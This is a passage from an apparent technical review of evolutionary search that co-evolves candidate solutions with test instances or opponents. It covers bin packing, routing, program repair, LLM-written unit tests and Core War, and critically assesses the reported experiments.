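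Some evidence suggests that the limit affects performance. If the five originals have FunSearch's Weibull sizes, turning them into the lognormal test distribution would change the size of about 29% of the items, compared with about 67% for the uniform distribution and 76% for the normal one. The strictest limit gave the best of the four results on lognormal sizes, and the loosest gave the best results on uniform and normal sizes. We would expect this pattern if a larger ε improves performance far from the original instances but worsens it near them, although each limit has only one reported result.

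The claim that existing methods "degrade by up to 19×" also needs care, because the figure compares two methods on one distribution rather than one method before and after a shift. It is EoH's 5.30% on exponential sizes divided by the new method's 0.27% with ε = 0.005. It also uses a different limit from the main results. Best-fit reached 0.30% on the same test.

### How much the search for hard instances contributed

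*RAISE* also reports that removing the search for hard instances raised average waste from 1.95% to 3.60% over all 60 test sets, which cover twelve combinations of list length and capacity. The remaining method is nearly the same as EoH, with the same language model and number of trial rules, yet EoH averaged about 5.45% on these sets. The gap between these two nearly identical methods is larger than the improvement credited to the hard instances. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of that improvement was luck.

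The results for the different limits are better evidence. Even the worst of them, 2.86%, beat the results from all three systems' rules that evolved on only the five Weibull instances (3.32% to 4.78%). Adding hard instances probably helps a search that starts from one narrow distribution.

Badly chosen instances can increase waste, however. When the instance search varied item sizes directly instead of mixing the nine shapes, waste rose to 3.98%, slightly more than with no hard instances. Removing the distance limit gave 2.01%, close to the full method, while skipping the step that moves instances back to the edge gave 5.96%. The descriptions of these last two changes overlap so much that it isn't clear why their results differ so widely, so the experiments don't settle whether evolved instances need a limit.

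A larger fixed set may be nearly as good. EoH-S reached 1.83% with fixed instances, even though the comparison used only one rule from a set designed to work together. Over all 60 test sets it averaged about 2.1%, the same as best-fit. This evidence is also flawed, because the main text lists 128 varied instances for EoH-S while an appendix lists the same five that the other methods used. The computation estimates, about 128,000 instance evaluations for EoH-S and about 17,900 for the search with hard instances, are consistent with the larger number. If the main text is right, evolving the instances reached a similar result with far less computation.

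Evolving the instances may not have been necessary. Each search for a bad instance tries only 32, so taking the worst of 32 random instances within the limit might work about as well. Comparing the method with that, or with a few dozen random instances fixed from the start, would separate the value of variety from the value of searching for failures.

The rule the search found relies heavily on the idea behind best-fit. It favors bins with little space left, rewards items that fill a large share of that space and adds a large bonus for an exact fit. Another term favors leaving room for more items, each assumed to be 0.6 times the size of the current one. Measures relative to the current item and bin should transfer better than a fixed threshold such as 21 units, because they adjust when the sizes change.

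The same method, with the limit ε kept at 0.002, also evolved rules for scheduling jobs on machines and for routing vehicles. These results are useful because nobody appears to have tuned the limit on these test sets. The new rules beat the better of EoH and ReEvo, another system that evolves rules on fixed instances, by only 0.1% and 0.9% in two scheduling settings and by 0.4% and 0.1% in two routing settings. They were 0.1% worse in a third routing setting.

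### Rewarding difficulty or difference

Two other systems use a language model to help evolve instances, and neither limits how far the instances can move from the originals. The systems reward instances differently, but both work on the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and related problems.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ACEvo*, evolve programs that generate instances. A generator scores well if the current rule $h$ does badly compared with the optimum, or with the best known solution. If $f(h(x_i))$ is the cost of the rule's solution to instance $x_i$ and $f^*(x_i)$ is the lowest cost known, the generator's reward is the optimality gap

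$$\text{gap}(h)=\frac{\sum_{i} f(h(x_i))}{\sum_{i} f^*(x_i)}-1 .$$

Comparing with the optimum excludes instances that are useless because every rule solves them optimally. If bins have capacity 200 and all items have size 101, for example, each bin holds only one item, so every rule is optimal and the gap is zero. But the gap can still be high on another kind of useless instance, where all the rules fail equally.

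Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, reward instances for separating two rules, A and B. If $c_A(x)$ and $c_B(x)$ are the costs of the two rules' solutions to instance $x$, the margin is their ratio:

$$M(x)=\frac{c_A(x)}{c_B(x)}.$$

A high margin means B wins clearly, and a low one means A does. MOSAIC looks first for instances with high margins and then for ones with low margins. If it can't find wins for both rules, it treats one rule as simply better than the other.

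| | Optimal tour | Rule A's tour | Rule B's tour | A's optimality gap | Margin, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 100 | 110 | 108 | 10% | 1.02 |
| Instance 2 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Instance 3 | 100 | 130 | 104 | 30% | 1.25 |

If A is the current rule, ACEvo's reward favors instance 2, which is the hardest but doesn't help to choose between the rules. MOSAIC's reward favors instance 3. Preferring informative instances to difficult ones also kept searches engaged on the majority task. The margin also doesn't require the optimal solution, which can take a lot of computation to find. However, it doesn't detect any fault that the two rules share.

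### Results on ACEvo's own instances and on others

In ACEvo's main experiment, the evolved rule guides a local search, which repeatedly improves a complete tour. The table compares ACEvo's average optimality gap with the best rival method's at two problem sizes.

| | 400 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instances, ACEvo | 0.86% | 1.66% |
| Ordinary instances, best rival | 0.74% | 1.65% |
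| Evolved hard instances, ACEvo | 5.48% | 7.67% |
| Evolved hard instances, best rival | 7.29% | 7.79% |

ACEvo has a clear advantage only on the hard instances, and that advantage nearly disappears at 1,000 cities. The hard instances came from generators that evolved alongside ACEvo's rules, so only ACEvo's rules had a chance to adapt to them. On ordinary instances, the rivals are slightly better at both sizes.

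TSPLIB, a long-established public collection, is a fairer test because neither side of the contest produced it. Duan and colleagues say their rule consistently has the lowest gap there, but in their table it is best or tied for best on 56 of 63 instances, including many small ones that several methods solve equally well. One of the seven exceptions is the 439-city instance, where the rule's gap was 0.60% and ReEvo's was 0.13%. Still, the rule had the lowest gap on most of the instances with more than 1,000 cities, so its gains from the hard instances carried over to other kinds of instances.

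They also ran the search without feedback from the contest between rules and generators. The generated instances became easier, with a gap of 7.76% instead of 10.43%, but the final rule's gap on hard instances rose from 8.10% to 11.43%. This supports using adversarial instances to improve performance on other hard instances, but it doesn't show whether those instances resemble the ones a delivery company would meet.

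### A specialist for each region

MOSAIC looks for rules that suit different kinds of instances, rather than one rule that works everywhere. It divides the possible instances into a grid by two measurable features. For the traveling salesman problem, one feature is the share of distinct values among the distances between cities, and the other describes how the cities form groups of near neighbors. Each occupied cell of the grid holds up to three instances and the rule that does best on them.

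In each round, the system picks ten pairs of rules from distant parts of the grid. For each pair, a language model writes a function that generates and alters instances, and an evolutionary loop uses this function to find instances with extreme margins. The system then trains a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions about the features, to predict where each rule tends to win. Instances that fit the tree's prediction enter the grid. The language model also compares the two rules and writes notes on how to improve them. The system stores these notes in the relevant cells and uses them when writing new rules.

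At the end, the system uses separate validation instances to choose a portfolio, a small set of rules with different strengths. It starts with the best single rule, then repeatedly adds the rule that most improves the set's results. A portfolio of three gets the score of its best solution to each instance. This table gives the average optimality gaps at the largest test sizes when the system uses OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model.

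| Problem | MOSAIC, best of three | Best rival LLM system, best of three | One simple hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman, 200 cities | 12.18% | 15.21% | 27.84% |
| Vehicle routing, 100 customers | 13.32% | 18.19% | 31.45% |
| Knapsack, 500 items | 0.177% | 0.414% | 0.135% |

(The knapsack problem is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.) The gaps are much larger than ACEvo's because these rules build a tour one city at a time and never go back to improve it.

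MOSAIC beat the other language-model systems at every size and with both models that Gungordu and colleagues tried. But on the largest knapsack instances, its three rules together did worse than the single rule of packing items with the highest value-to-weight ratio first. With five rules, MOSAIC's gap fell to 0.118% and it beat that rule. As with best-fit, a simple rule remains a strong baseline on some instances.

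The evolved instances explain only part of the advantage. In tests on the traveling salesman problem, the full system had an average gap of 9.57%. Keeping the grid's instances fixed at the original 64 raised the gap to 10.24% (7% worse), and replacing the grid with an ordinary population raised it to 13.12% (37% worse). Keeping a specialist for each region therefore mattered much more than storing new instances. The 0.67-point increase from fixed instances is about as large as the typical variation between runs, and each condition had only six runs.

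The 7% may understate what evolved instances contribute, because the version with fixed instances still evolved new ones to compare pairs of rules. It did not add them to the grid, but they could still influence which notes the system wrote and where it stored those notes. Testing a version with no evolved instances would show their full effect.

All the rival systems trained on 64 instances with randomly scattered cities, while the test sets also included grids, rings and clusters. A fixed training set with a few examples of each layout might have narrowed the gap. Users could easily make such a set if they knew which layouts to expect, but evolving instances is more useful when they don't.

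### What a portfolio changes

A portfolio makes distribution shift easier to handle because no single rule has to be good everywhere. The comparison above gives every system three attempts, but it favors systems that evolve rules to complement one another over those that look for one good rule. The published results start at the best of three, so they don't show whether MOSAIC's best single rule would beat its rivals'.

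Using the best of three solutions is reasonable when the whole problem is known in advance. A delivery company can run three routing rules on tomorrow's orders and use the shortest route, although this takes three times the computing. In online bin packing, the program has to place each item before the next one arrives, so it can't pack the list three ways and keep the best result. It would need another rule to choose among the three, based only on the items that have already arrived, and that rule could overfit to its own training instances.

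## Software repair and code generation: when the tests may also be wrong

Any list of items can test a packing rule, because a program can score the result by counting bins. A test of ordinary software also needs the correct output for its input, which somebody has to know. When a search repairs or writes code, its candidates can therefore overfit to a few correct tests, and the new tests it generates can be wrong.

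### Patches that passed the tests but fixed nothing

Automated program repair starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. The search edits the code until every test passes. GenProg, a well-known evolutionary repair system, deletes statements or inserts copies of statements from elsewhere in the program, and scores each patched version by the tests it passes. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

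Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests that GenProg had used to accept them. The other 304 were accepted because the scoring was flawed, not because there were too few tests. Some test scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error. For bugs in PHP, GenProg ran the test script on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

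Of the 110 patches that did pass, five were correct, and together they fixed two bugs. All but six of the 110 amounted to deleting some code or leaving a function early. Often one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature removed the failure. In libtiff, a library for image files, the patches deleted a faulty safety check and reopened a vulnerability that could let an attacker run code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

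They also improved the tests by repairing the scripts and adding a test to expose the fault in each wrong patch, then ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. This was co-evolution of tests by hand, and it made the score more accurate but produced no better programs. A rival system could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could reach only three of those patches. The score also did little to guide the search, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test and a patch could not improve the score until it passed that test.

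Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting in repair with held-out tests. They used 778 faulty student submissions to six short programming assignments. Each assignment had six to nine tests written by the instructor from the requirements, and a similar number generated by a tool from a model solution. The searches used only the instructor's tests, and the generated tests were held out. GenProg found a passing patch for 60% of the submissions, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches got worse when the search used fewer of the instructor's tests. If a submission already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break held-out behavior than to fix it. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did about as well as the students.

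Smith and colleagues also swapped the two test sets. Patches fitted to the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches fitted to the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. They conclude that the origin of the tests matters, although the instructor's tests may simply have been harder to pass.

### The oracle problem

A generated test consists of an input and an expected output. A computer can produce endless inputs, but a new input is useful only if there is a way to tell whether the program's output is right. Software engineers call such a method an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. Oracles commonly come from three sources.

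| Oracle | How it checks an output | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | Tests the output against written conditions | The conditions exist, and none is missing or wrong |
| Reference program | Compares the output with the reference's output | The reference is correct, and the input is one it should handle |
| Agreement among programs | Compares the output with the most common one | Programs rarely make the same mistake |

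In repair, the faulty program can act as the reference for behavior that should stay the same, but not for inputs that trigger the bug.

A specification can be used to reject a wrong answer without computing the right one. For sorting, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. For the input 4, 3, 2, 1, the output 1, 4, 2, 3 fails because 4 comes before 2. If whoever wrote the specification forgot the second condition, a program that filled the list with zeros would pass.

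Arcuri and Yao (2007), in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification*, used this kind of oracle to evolve programs and tests together. They rewarded programs for passing tests and tests for making programs fail. Arcuri and Yao (2008), in *A Novel Co-Evolutionary Approach to Automatic Software Bug Fixing*, then fixed bugs in a sorting program, starting from the faulty program and its specification.

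Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, uses an example to show why a fixed test set is risky. The task is to classify a triangle from its three sides, with 0 for "not a triangle", 1 for scalene, 2 for isosceles and 3 for equilateral. The four tests are (5, −2, 3), (4, 3, 6), (9, 9, 16) and (3, 3, 3), and their correct answers are 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A program that returns $a+b-c$ passes all four.

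Arcuri compared evolving the tests with drawing 100 new random tests in each generation, a control that the studies of sorting networks and symbolic regression mostly lacked. A third version evolved the tests in separate groups, one for each way of breaking the specification. In each cell below, the first number is how many of 100 runs ended with a correct program. The second is how many ended with a wrong program that passed every test in the final set.

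| Task | New random tests | Evolved tests | Evolved in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two items | 0 / 85 | 12 / 1 | 18 / 0 |
| Put two items in order | 0 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| The same, with a swap function supplied | 0 / 94 | 18 / 66 | 91 / 7 |
| Sort a list, with an ordering function supplied | 97 / 2 | 97 / 1 | 86 / 6 |
| Classify a triangle | 0 / 0 | 0 / 72 | 13 / 36 |

On the swapping and ordering tasks, evolved tests exposed faults that random ones missed, though in the second row no run found a correct program. On triangles, evolving the tests as one group worked worse than using random tests. In 72 runs the final program was wrong but passed all the evolved tests, while no final program passed all the random ones. Evolved tests can therefore miss faults that random tests catch, even with a perfect oracle.

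Few real programs have a formal specification. In *Evolutionary Testing for Program Repair*, Ruan, Nguyen and colleagues wrote partial oracles by hand from users' bug reports. They could do this for 39 of 59 Java bugs; for the rest, the report was missing or too vague. One report concerned a function that could return infinity, so the oracle checks that the result lies between zero and the largest number the computer can store, and it would accept any wrong number in that range.

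The EvoRepair system evolves patches and tests in turn. The new tests eliminated about 10,000 of 14,500 patches, or 69%. EvoRepair correctly fixed eight of the 39 bugs, compared with seven for ARJA, an earlier evolutionary system that used only the original tests. Developers who have to read the patches benefit more clearly, because EvoRepair kept at most 20 per bug, while ARJA produced more than 200 on average. As with GenProg, better tests removed many bad patches but led to few additional correct ones.

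### One model writes the programs and the tests

*CoCoEvo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) relies on agreement alone. A language model writes both the programs and the tests, including the expected outputs, from a description of the task. Each search runs for ten rounds and maintains ten programs and at least ten tests. The model varies the programs by merging or rewriting them. When it writes new tests, its prompt includes the existing tests, the best current program and the lines of that program that the tests have not yet run.

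The search scores a program by how many others behave in the same way and how many tests they pass. Let $P_i$ be the set of programs that pass exactly the same tests as program $i$, itself included, and let $T_i$ be the set of those tests. The program's score is

$$F_i=\sqrt{|P_i|}\;|T_i|.$$

The square root limits the influence of large groups. A group of nine programs that pass two tests scores 6, and so does a group of four programs that pass three.

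A test's confidence is its pass rate, weighted by the scores of the programs that pass it. With $M_{ij}=1$ if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise,

$$C_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_{ij}F_i .$$

Selecting tests by confidence alone would fill the population with easy tests that every program passes. The search therefore also calculates how well each test separates the programs. If a share $p_j$ of the programs pass test $j$, its discrimination is

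$$H_j=-p_j\log_2 p_j-(1-p_j)\log_2(1-p_j),$$

which is highest when half the programs pass. This is another measure of informativeness. The search keeps the Pareto front, meaning every test that no other test dominates on these two measures. It then drops tests with below-average confidence, because a wrong test can also split the programs evenly.

### Why rewarding failures favors wrong tests

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. Six of ten programs are correct. The other four start with a running maximum of 0, so they return 0 when every number is negative. The model has written four tests, two of them with wrong answers.

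| Input | Expected output | Correct programs that pass | Faulty programs that pass | Failures | Confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 4.54 | 0 |
| −5, −2 | −2 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 4 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| −3, −1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 6 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| 4, 9, 6 | 6 (wrong) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If tests are rewarded for making programs fail, the two wrong tests rank highest. Every program fails if tests like the last one dominate, and the search disengages. If tests like the third dominate instead, the faulty programs outscore the correct ones.

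Suppose a test is rewarded for each program that fails it, and a share $q$ of the programs give the right answer to some input. A share $1-q$ will fail a correct test on that input. At least $q$ will fail a wrong test, because every correct program fails it. The wrong test therefore scores higher once $q$ exceeds one half, and its advantage grows as the programs improve. Hillis could safely reward tests for the failures they caused because a sorting network's output is easy to check.

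The Pareto rule keeps the first two tests in the table. The third has the same discrimination as the second but lower confidence, and the fourth has lower confidence than the first and no better discrimination. The second test's confidence is also above the four-test average of 2.27.

Li and colleagues compared these rewards on LeetCode-Contest, a set of 80 contest problems with an average of 644 true tests each. They removed the worked examples from the problem statements so the model couldn't copy them. These are the results with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024.

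| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One program picked at random, no evolution | 44.00% |
| Evolved programs, tests rewarded for failures | 37.00% |
| Evolved programs, tests rewarded for pass rate | 51.50% |
| Evolved programs, tests rewarded for confidence | 51.50% |
| Evolved programs, tests not evolved | 51.75% |
| Evolved programs, tests chosen by the Pareto rule | 55.75% |

Rewarding failures led to about 15 fewer solved problems than the Pareto rule, and did worse than picking a program at random. Li and colleagues attribute this to faulty tests taking over the population. Rewarding pass rate or confidence was no better than leaving the tests unchanged. Only the Pareto rule did better, and its four-point lead is about three problems. The figures are averages over five repetitions of the final program selection, not five complete searches, so they don't measure how much of that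 lead is due to luck.

The complete method has broader support. CoCoEvo beat CodeT by 3.5 to 8.25 points with each of four models. CodeT picks a program by the same kind of agreement but does not evolve anything. The experiments also show that wrong tests can do harm. In Self-Repair, the model rewrites a program after seeing which tests it fails. When the model had also written the tests, Self-Repair did worse than picking a program at random with all four models.

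### Does feedback produce better tests?

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, examined test generation with two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They used contest problems with real submissions that the contest site had either accepted or rejected as faulty. On 114 problems, the models' expected outputs matched those of three accepted programs only 28% and 50% of the time, respectively, even though the comparison left out inputs on which the three programs disagreed.

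A common shortcut is to ignore the model's answer and run one accepted program to get the expected output. This fails when the input violates the problem's constraints. Suppose a problem guarantees that a list has at least one item, and a mutation empties the list. The accepted program might print 0 while several faulty ones crash, so the test gets credit for exposing them, even though those crashes might never happen on valid input.

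In the study, adding six mutated inputs to the model's original three seemed to raise the share of held-out faulty programs caught by about 12 percentage points with each model. Liang and colleagues then ran the other accepted programs on the selected tests and discarded any test on which the programs' outputs differed, which reduced the gain to about 2 points. Two doctoral students reviewed a sample of such inputs from the whole study, and both judged an estimated 94% of them invalid, after weighting.

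The table gives the share of held-out faulty programs caught by tests that survived this check. Every method could keep at most three tests per problem.

| Source of the inputs | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One model call, three inputs | 10.6% | 12.9% |
| One call, plus six mutations | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| Three separate calls, nine inputs | 23.6% | 21.1% |
| Nine mutations of the problem's own examples, no calls | 27.6% | 27.6% |

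Asking the model again worked better than mutating its first inputs, although it took three calls instead of one. Mutating the examples in the problem statement worked better still, probably because those examples are valid inputs. The mutations did not depend on earlier results, so the experiment tests only a very simple kind of evolution.

A second experiment gave each model feedback over three rounds on which faulty programs its earlier inputs had caught. A placebo version used the same format and similar counts but matched inputs to faulty programs at random. Compared with independent calls, real feedback lowered the catch rate by 6.1 points with the older model and raised it by 2.7 with the newer one. The placebo had nearly the same effects, −6.2 and +3.2. On 138 further problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 and 0.3 points, and the larger difference disappeared after the researchers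 equalized the number of usable tests. The models seem to have responded more to the longer conversation than to the information in it. Stronger models might make better use of the feedback, but a study would need the same placebo to show it.

Reinforcement learning can use a similar contest to train a model. In CURE (2025), a coder and a unit tester, which writes small tests of individual functions, train each other without reference solutions. Both are rewarded based on how the coder's programs perform on the tester's tests. CoCoEvo's tests serve one problem, but training changes the model itself, so a tendency to write wrong tests could carry over to later problems. Liang and colleagues, who did not test CURE, argue that attributing an improvement to this kind of training requires an independent oracle and a control that keeps the interaction but scrambles the feedback.

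### When programs and tests share a mistake

In the example of the largest number, selecting tests by agreement worked because most of the programs were correct. Suppose instead that six programs wrongly start from 0 and four are correct. The faulty programs now score 4.90 and the correct ones 4.00. The wrong test on −3, −1 has a confidence of 2.94, while the correct test on −5, −2 has 1.60. The Pareto rule keeps the wrong test and drops the correct one, and the search returns a faulty program. More rounds may only strengthen the error, because each new program with the same mistake adds to the apparent agreement.

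How often this happens depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose each program has a 30% chance of making a particular mistake. If ten programs err independently, there is about a 5% chance that six or more make it. But if the model misreads 30% of problems and repeats the misreading in every program it writes, all ten programs are wrong on 30% of problems. The model's tests for those problems will probably contain the same misreading.

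CoCoEvo is exposed to this risk because the same model writes both the programs and the tests. The model is also given the best current program when it writes new tests, so it may write tests that expect that program's behavior even where it is wrong. Li and colleagues could check both programs and tests against correct answers, but did not report how often a wrong program passed a wrong test. The programs and tests can't share all their mistakes, because CodeT, which chooses programs by agreement, beat random choice by 3.5 to 11 points with every model.

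Arcuri found signs of shared faults in programs evolved without a language model. Of 100 programs evolved separately to find the largest value in a list, 15 were correct. When groups of ten of these programs voted on each answer, none of the 100 groups was right on every input. Arcuri suggests that the wrong programs had the same kinds of fault. Voting did help on the triangle problem. Among programs that had passed all their final tests, 27% were correct, but groups of nine were right in 53 of 100 trials.

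Checking tests against programs by different people is probably safer than checking them against programs by one model, but Liang and colleagues warn that accepted submissions can share defects too. A different model could write the tests without seeing the programs, though models with similar training may misread a problem in similar ways. The examples in a problem statement are a better check because they come from the person who set the task. Removing these examples kept the CoCoEvo experiment clean, but an ordinary user has no reason to remove them.

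If the programs split into two large groups, the search can also find an input on which the groups disagree and ask the user for the right output. The answer would eliminate at least one group. As with the robot models, checking a few ordinary cases on which all the programs agree could reveal a mistake they share.

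## Core War programs: a growing set of past opponents

When programs compete directly, the rules of the game determine which program wins, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. Each opponent can serve as a test case. Choosing the opponents is hard because a program that reliably beats one may lose to most of the others.

### A game of crashing programs

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator loads them at random positions and runs one instruction from each in turn. Nothing separates code from data, so a program can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. The usual attack is to write a DAT instruction where the opponent is about to run. A process that executes a DAT stops, and a program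 with no processes left is eliminated.

Some programs scatter DATs through memory, some search for the opponent first, and some make copies of themselves. A program can also start extra processes, and its opponent has to stop them all. The shortest well-known program, the Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell and so moves through memory. It is hard to stop but seldom wins, because an opponent it overwrites usually ends up running the same instruction, and the battle is a draw.

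Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write and edit Core War programs. They averaged each result over 20 battles with different starting positions. A battle between $N$ programs lasts up to $T=80{,}000$ steps, and at each step the programs still alive share $N/T$ points equally. With $A_i(\tau)=1$ if program $i$ is alive at step $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, its score is

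$$F_i=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_j A_j(\tau)}.$$

If two programs both survive, each scores 1. If one crashes the other a quarter of the way through, the winner scores 1.75 and the loser 0.25.

### One search for each human opponent

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran one 1,000-step search for each of 294 human-written programs, scoring candidates only against that fixed opponent.

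| Programs | Result against the 294 human programs |
|---|---|
| One program from the model, no evolution | Beat 1.7% on average |
| All the evolved programs together | Beat 89.1%, beat or tied 96.3% |
| One evolved program | Beat or tied 27.9% on average |

A human program counts toward the 96.3% if at least one evolved program beat or tied it. Matching that many in play would require knowing each opponent in advance and picking the right evolved program for it. A single evolved program entered against all opponents could be expected to match only about 82 of the 294 human programs.

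These searches improved true performance but still overfitted. The average of 27.9% is far above what the model achieved without evolution, even allowing for the ties, but far below what the programs achieved against their training opponents. They overfitted because each search tested its programs against only one opponent.

### Adding the earlier champions

The second experiment, which gives *Digital Red Queen* its name, adds opponents as the search proceeds. The name refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A run starts with one human-written program, $w_0$. The first round evolves a program $w_1$ to beat $w_0$, the second evolves $w_2$ to beat $w_0$ and $w_1$, and so on. Each round's winner joins the opponents and never changes again.

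The history length $K$ is the number of earlier champions that each round uses. In round $t$, the search looks for

$$w_t=\arg\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(w;\{w_{\max(0,\,t-K)},\dots,w_{t-1}\})\big],$$

where the expectation is over random starting positions. With $K=1$, each new program faces only the previous champion. With $K=3$, it faces the last three, all in the same memory at once.

Within a round, the search stores candidates in a grid, using a method called MAP-Elites. The axes are the number of processes a program starts and how much of the memory it uses. Each cell keeps only the best program of its kind. At each step, the search picks a stored program at random, asks the model to modify it, runs the result and stores it if it beats the program already in its cell. A mediocre program of an unusual kind can therefore survive and lead to a good one later. When Kumar and colleagues replaced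 the grid with a single cell, scores fell, especially in later rounds.

A longer history of opponents can slow the kind of cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. When each new champion is scored against all the earlier ones, adding one opponent changes only part of the score, so the best choice changes less often. In rock-paper-scissors the best choice still never settles, because every choice loses to another. A long history can end the cycling only if some strategy does well against all the old opponents, as the better rules for the majority task do.

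### Generality and three-way cycles

Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from 96 different human-written programs and compared several history lengths. They report 1,920 grids for the full method, which implies 20 rounds per run. They then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written programs. A champion's generality is the share of these programs that it beat or tied. Sakana AI's web summary of its research, *Digital Red Queen*, presents the method as a way to get robust programs without training on the test set. This description is fair because a run uses at most one of the 317 programs as an opponent, which could change its generality by only 0.3 percentage points.

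Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, including $K=1$. One champion beat 80.1% of the human programs and beat or tied 84.5% (268 of 317). Kumar and colleagues chose this program to show how good the results could be, so it isn't typical. Its 84.5% isn't comparable with the 27.9% from the first experiment, which is an average and was measured on a different collection of opponents. The rise in average generality across the 96 runs is much better evidence than this one program's score.

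A longer history also reduced cycles. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, and found 77% fewer across all runs with $K=10$ than with $K=1$.

This is direct evidence that keeping old opponents changes the outcome, because only the history length was meant to differ. But a three-way cycle among champions doesn't necessarily mean that the search returned to an old strategy, since three programs can beat one another in a cycle even if the search never revisits any of them. Ties also break a cycle, so the number of cycles would fall if champions from runs with a longer history drew more of their battles.

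That could happen, because programs in a crowded battle score points for surviving as well as for attacking. Suppose A crashes B halfway through a three-way battle while C only stays alive. A and C each score 1.25 and B scores 0.5, so C gains as much from the attack as A. In one-on-one tests, a program like C would draw many of its battles, and the generality measure counts draws as successes. Reporting wins and draws separately for each round would show how much of the improvement came from better attack.

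### Changing opponents or longer search?

Later champions faced changing opponents, but they also came from more search. Each round started with all the earlier champions in its grid, so the search built on its previous work. If every round took 1,000 steps, as in the fixed-target experiment, the round 20 champion came from 20,000 steps. The battles also became larger, with up to 11 programs running at once when $K=10$. That takes up to 5.5 times as many instructions per step as a two-program battle.

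Comparing history lengths doesn't show whether changing the opponents helped, because they changed in every run. The missing control is a search of 20,000 steps against the starting program alone. That search would probably produce less improvement, since a program that quickly crashes its only opponent already has nearly the maximum score of 2 and can improve only by winning sooner. A stronger control would be a search of the same length against ten fixed programs, which would test whether the opponents had to change during the search or only had to differ from one another.

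Kumar and colleagues also compared champions from different runs by their scores against the 317 human programs. The variance of these score profiles across runs fell over the rounds, meaning that the champions came to perform more alike. Their source code, compared using a numerical summary of the text, showed no such trend. Kumar and colleagues liken this pattern to convergent evolution, in which separate species arrive at similar traits by different routes.

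The convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The profiles also record which opponents a program beats, not how, so a replicator and a bomber with the same results would count as identical. The opponents also became more alike across runs. Each run began with its own human-written opponent, but that opponent is dropped after the first round with $K=1$ and after the tenth with $K=10$. From then on, all the opponents are programs that the same model wrote from the same instructions. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect the tendencies of GPT-4.1 mini. Repeating the runs with a different model could test this.

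Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict a program's generality from its source code, without running any battles. The predictions explained 46% of the variance on test programs (a correlation of about 0.68). They suggest using such a predictor to filter candidates, much as fitness predictors do in symbolic regression. However, this predictor was trained on results against the 317 human-written programs, so those programs would no longer be held-out cases if it were used in the search.

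### A comparison with fixed opponents

A study of another game does include searches with fixed opponents. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated boats. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the set of opponents and gives it a high weight. It also doubles the weight of whichever opponent the champion does worst against and retests promising candidates over 20 games per opponent instead of three.

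FAMOU's baselines, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, kept the same opponents throughout. Every search started from the same four hand-written programs and ran for 400 steps. The win rates below are averages over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Five original opponents | Five held-out opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, champions added | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 points |
| ShinkaEvolve, fixed opponents | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 points |
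| OpenEvolve, fixed opponents | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 points |

ShinkaEvolve did best against the opponents used in the search but lost about two thirds of its games against new ones. A user who looked only at results against the search opponents would choose the wrong system. With a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, FAMOU again had the highest win rate against held-out opponents, at 53.0%, versus 33.5% for ShinkaEvolve and 26.2% for OpenEvolve.

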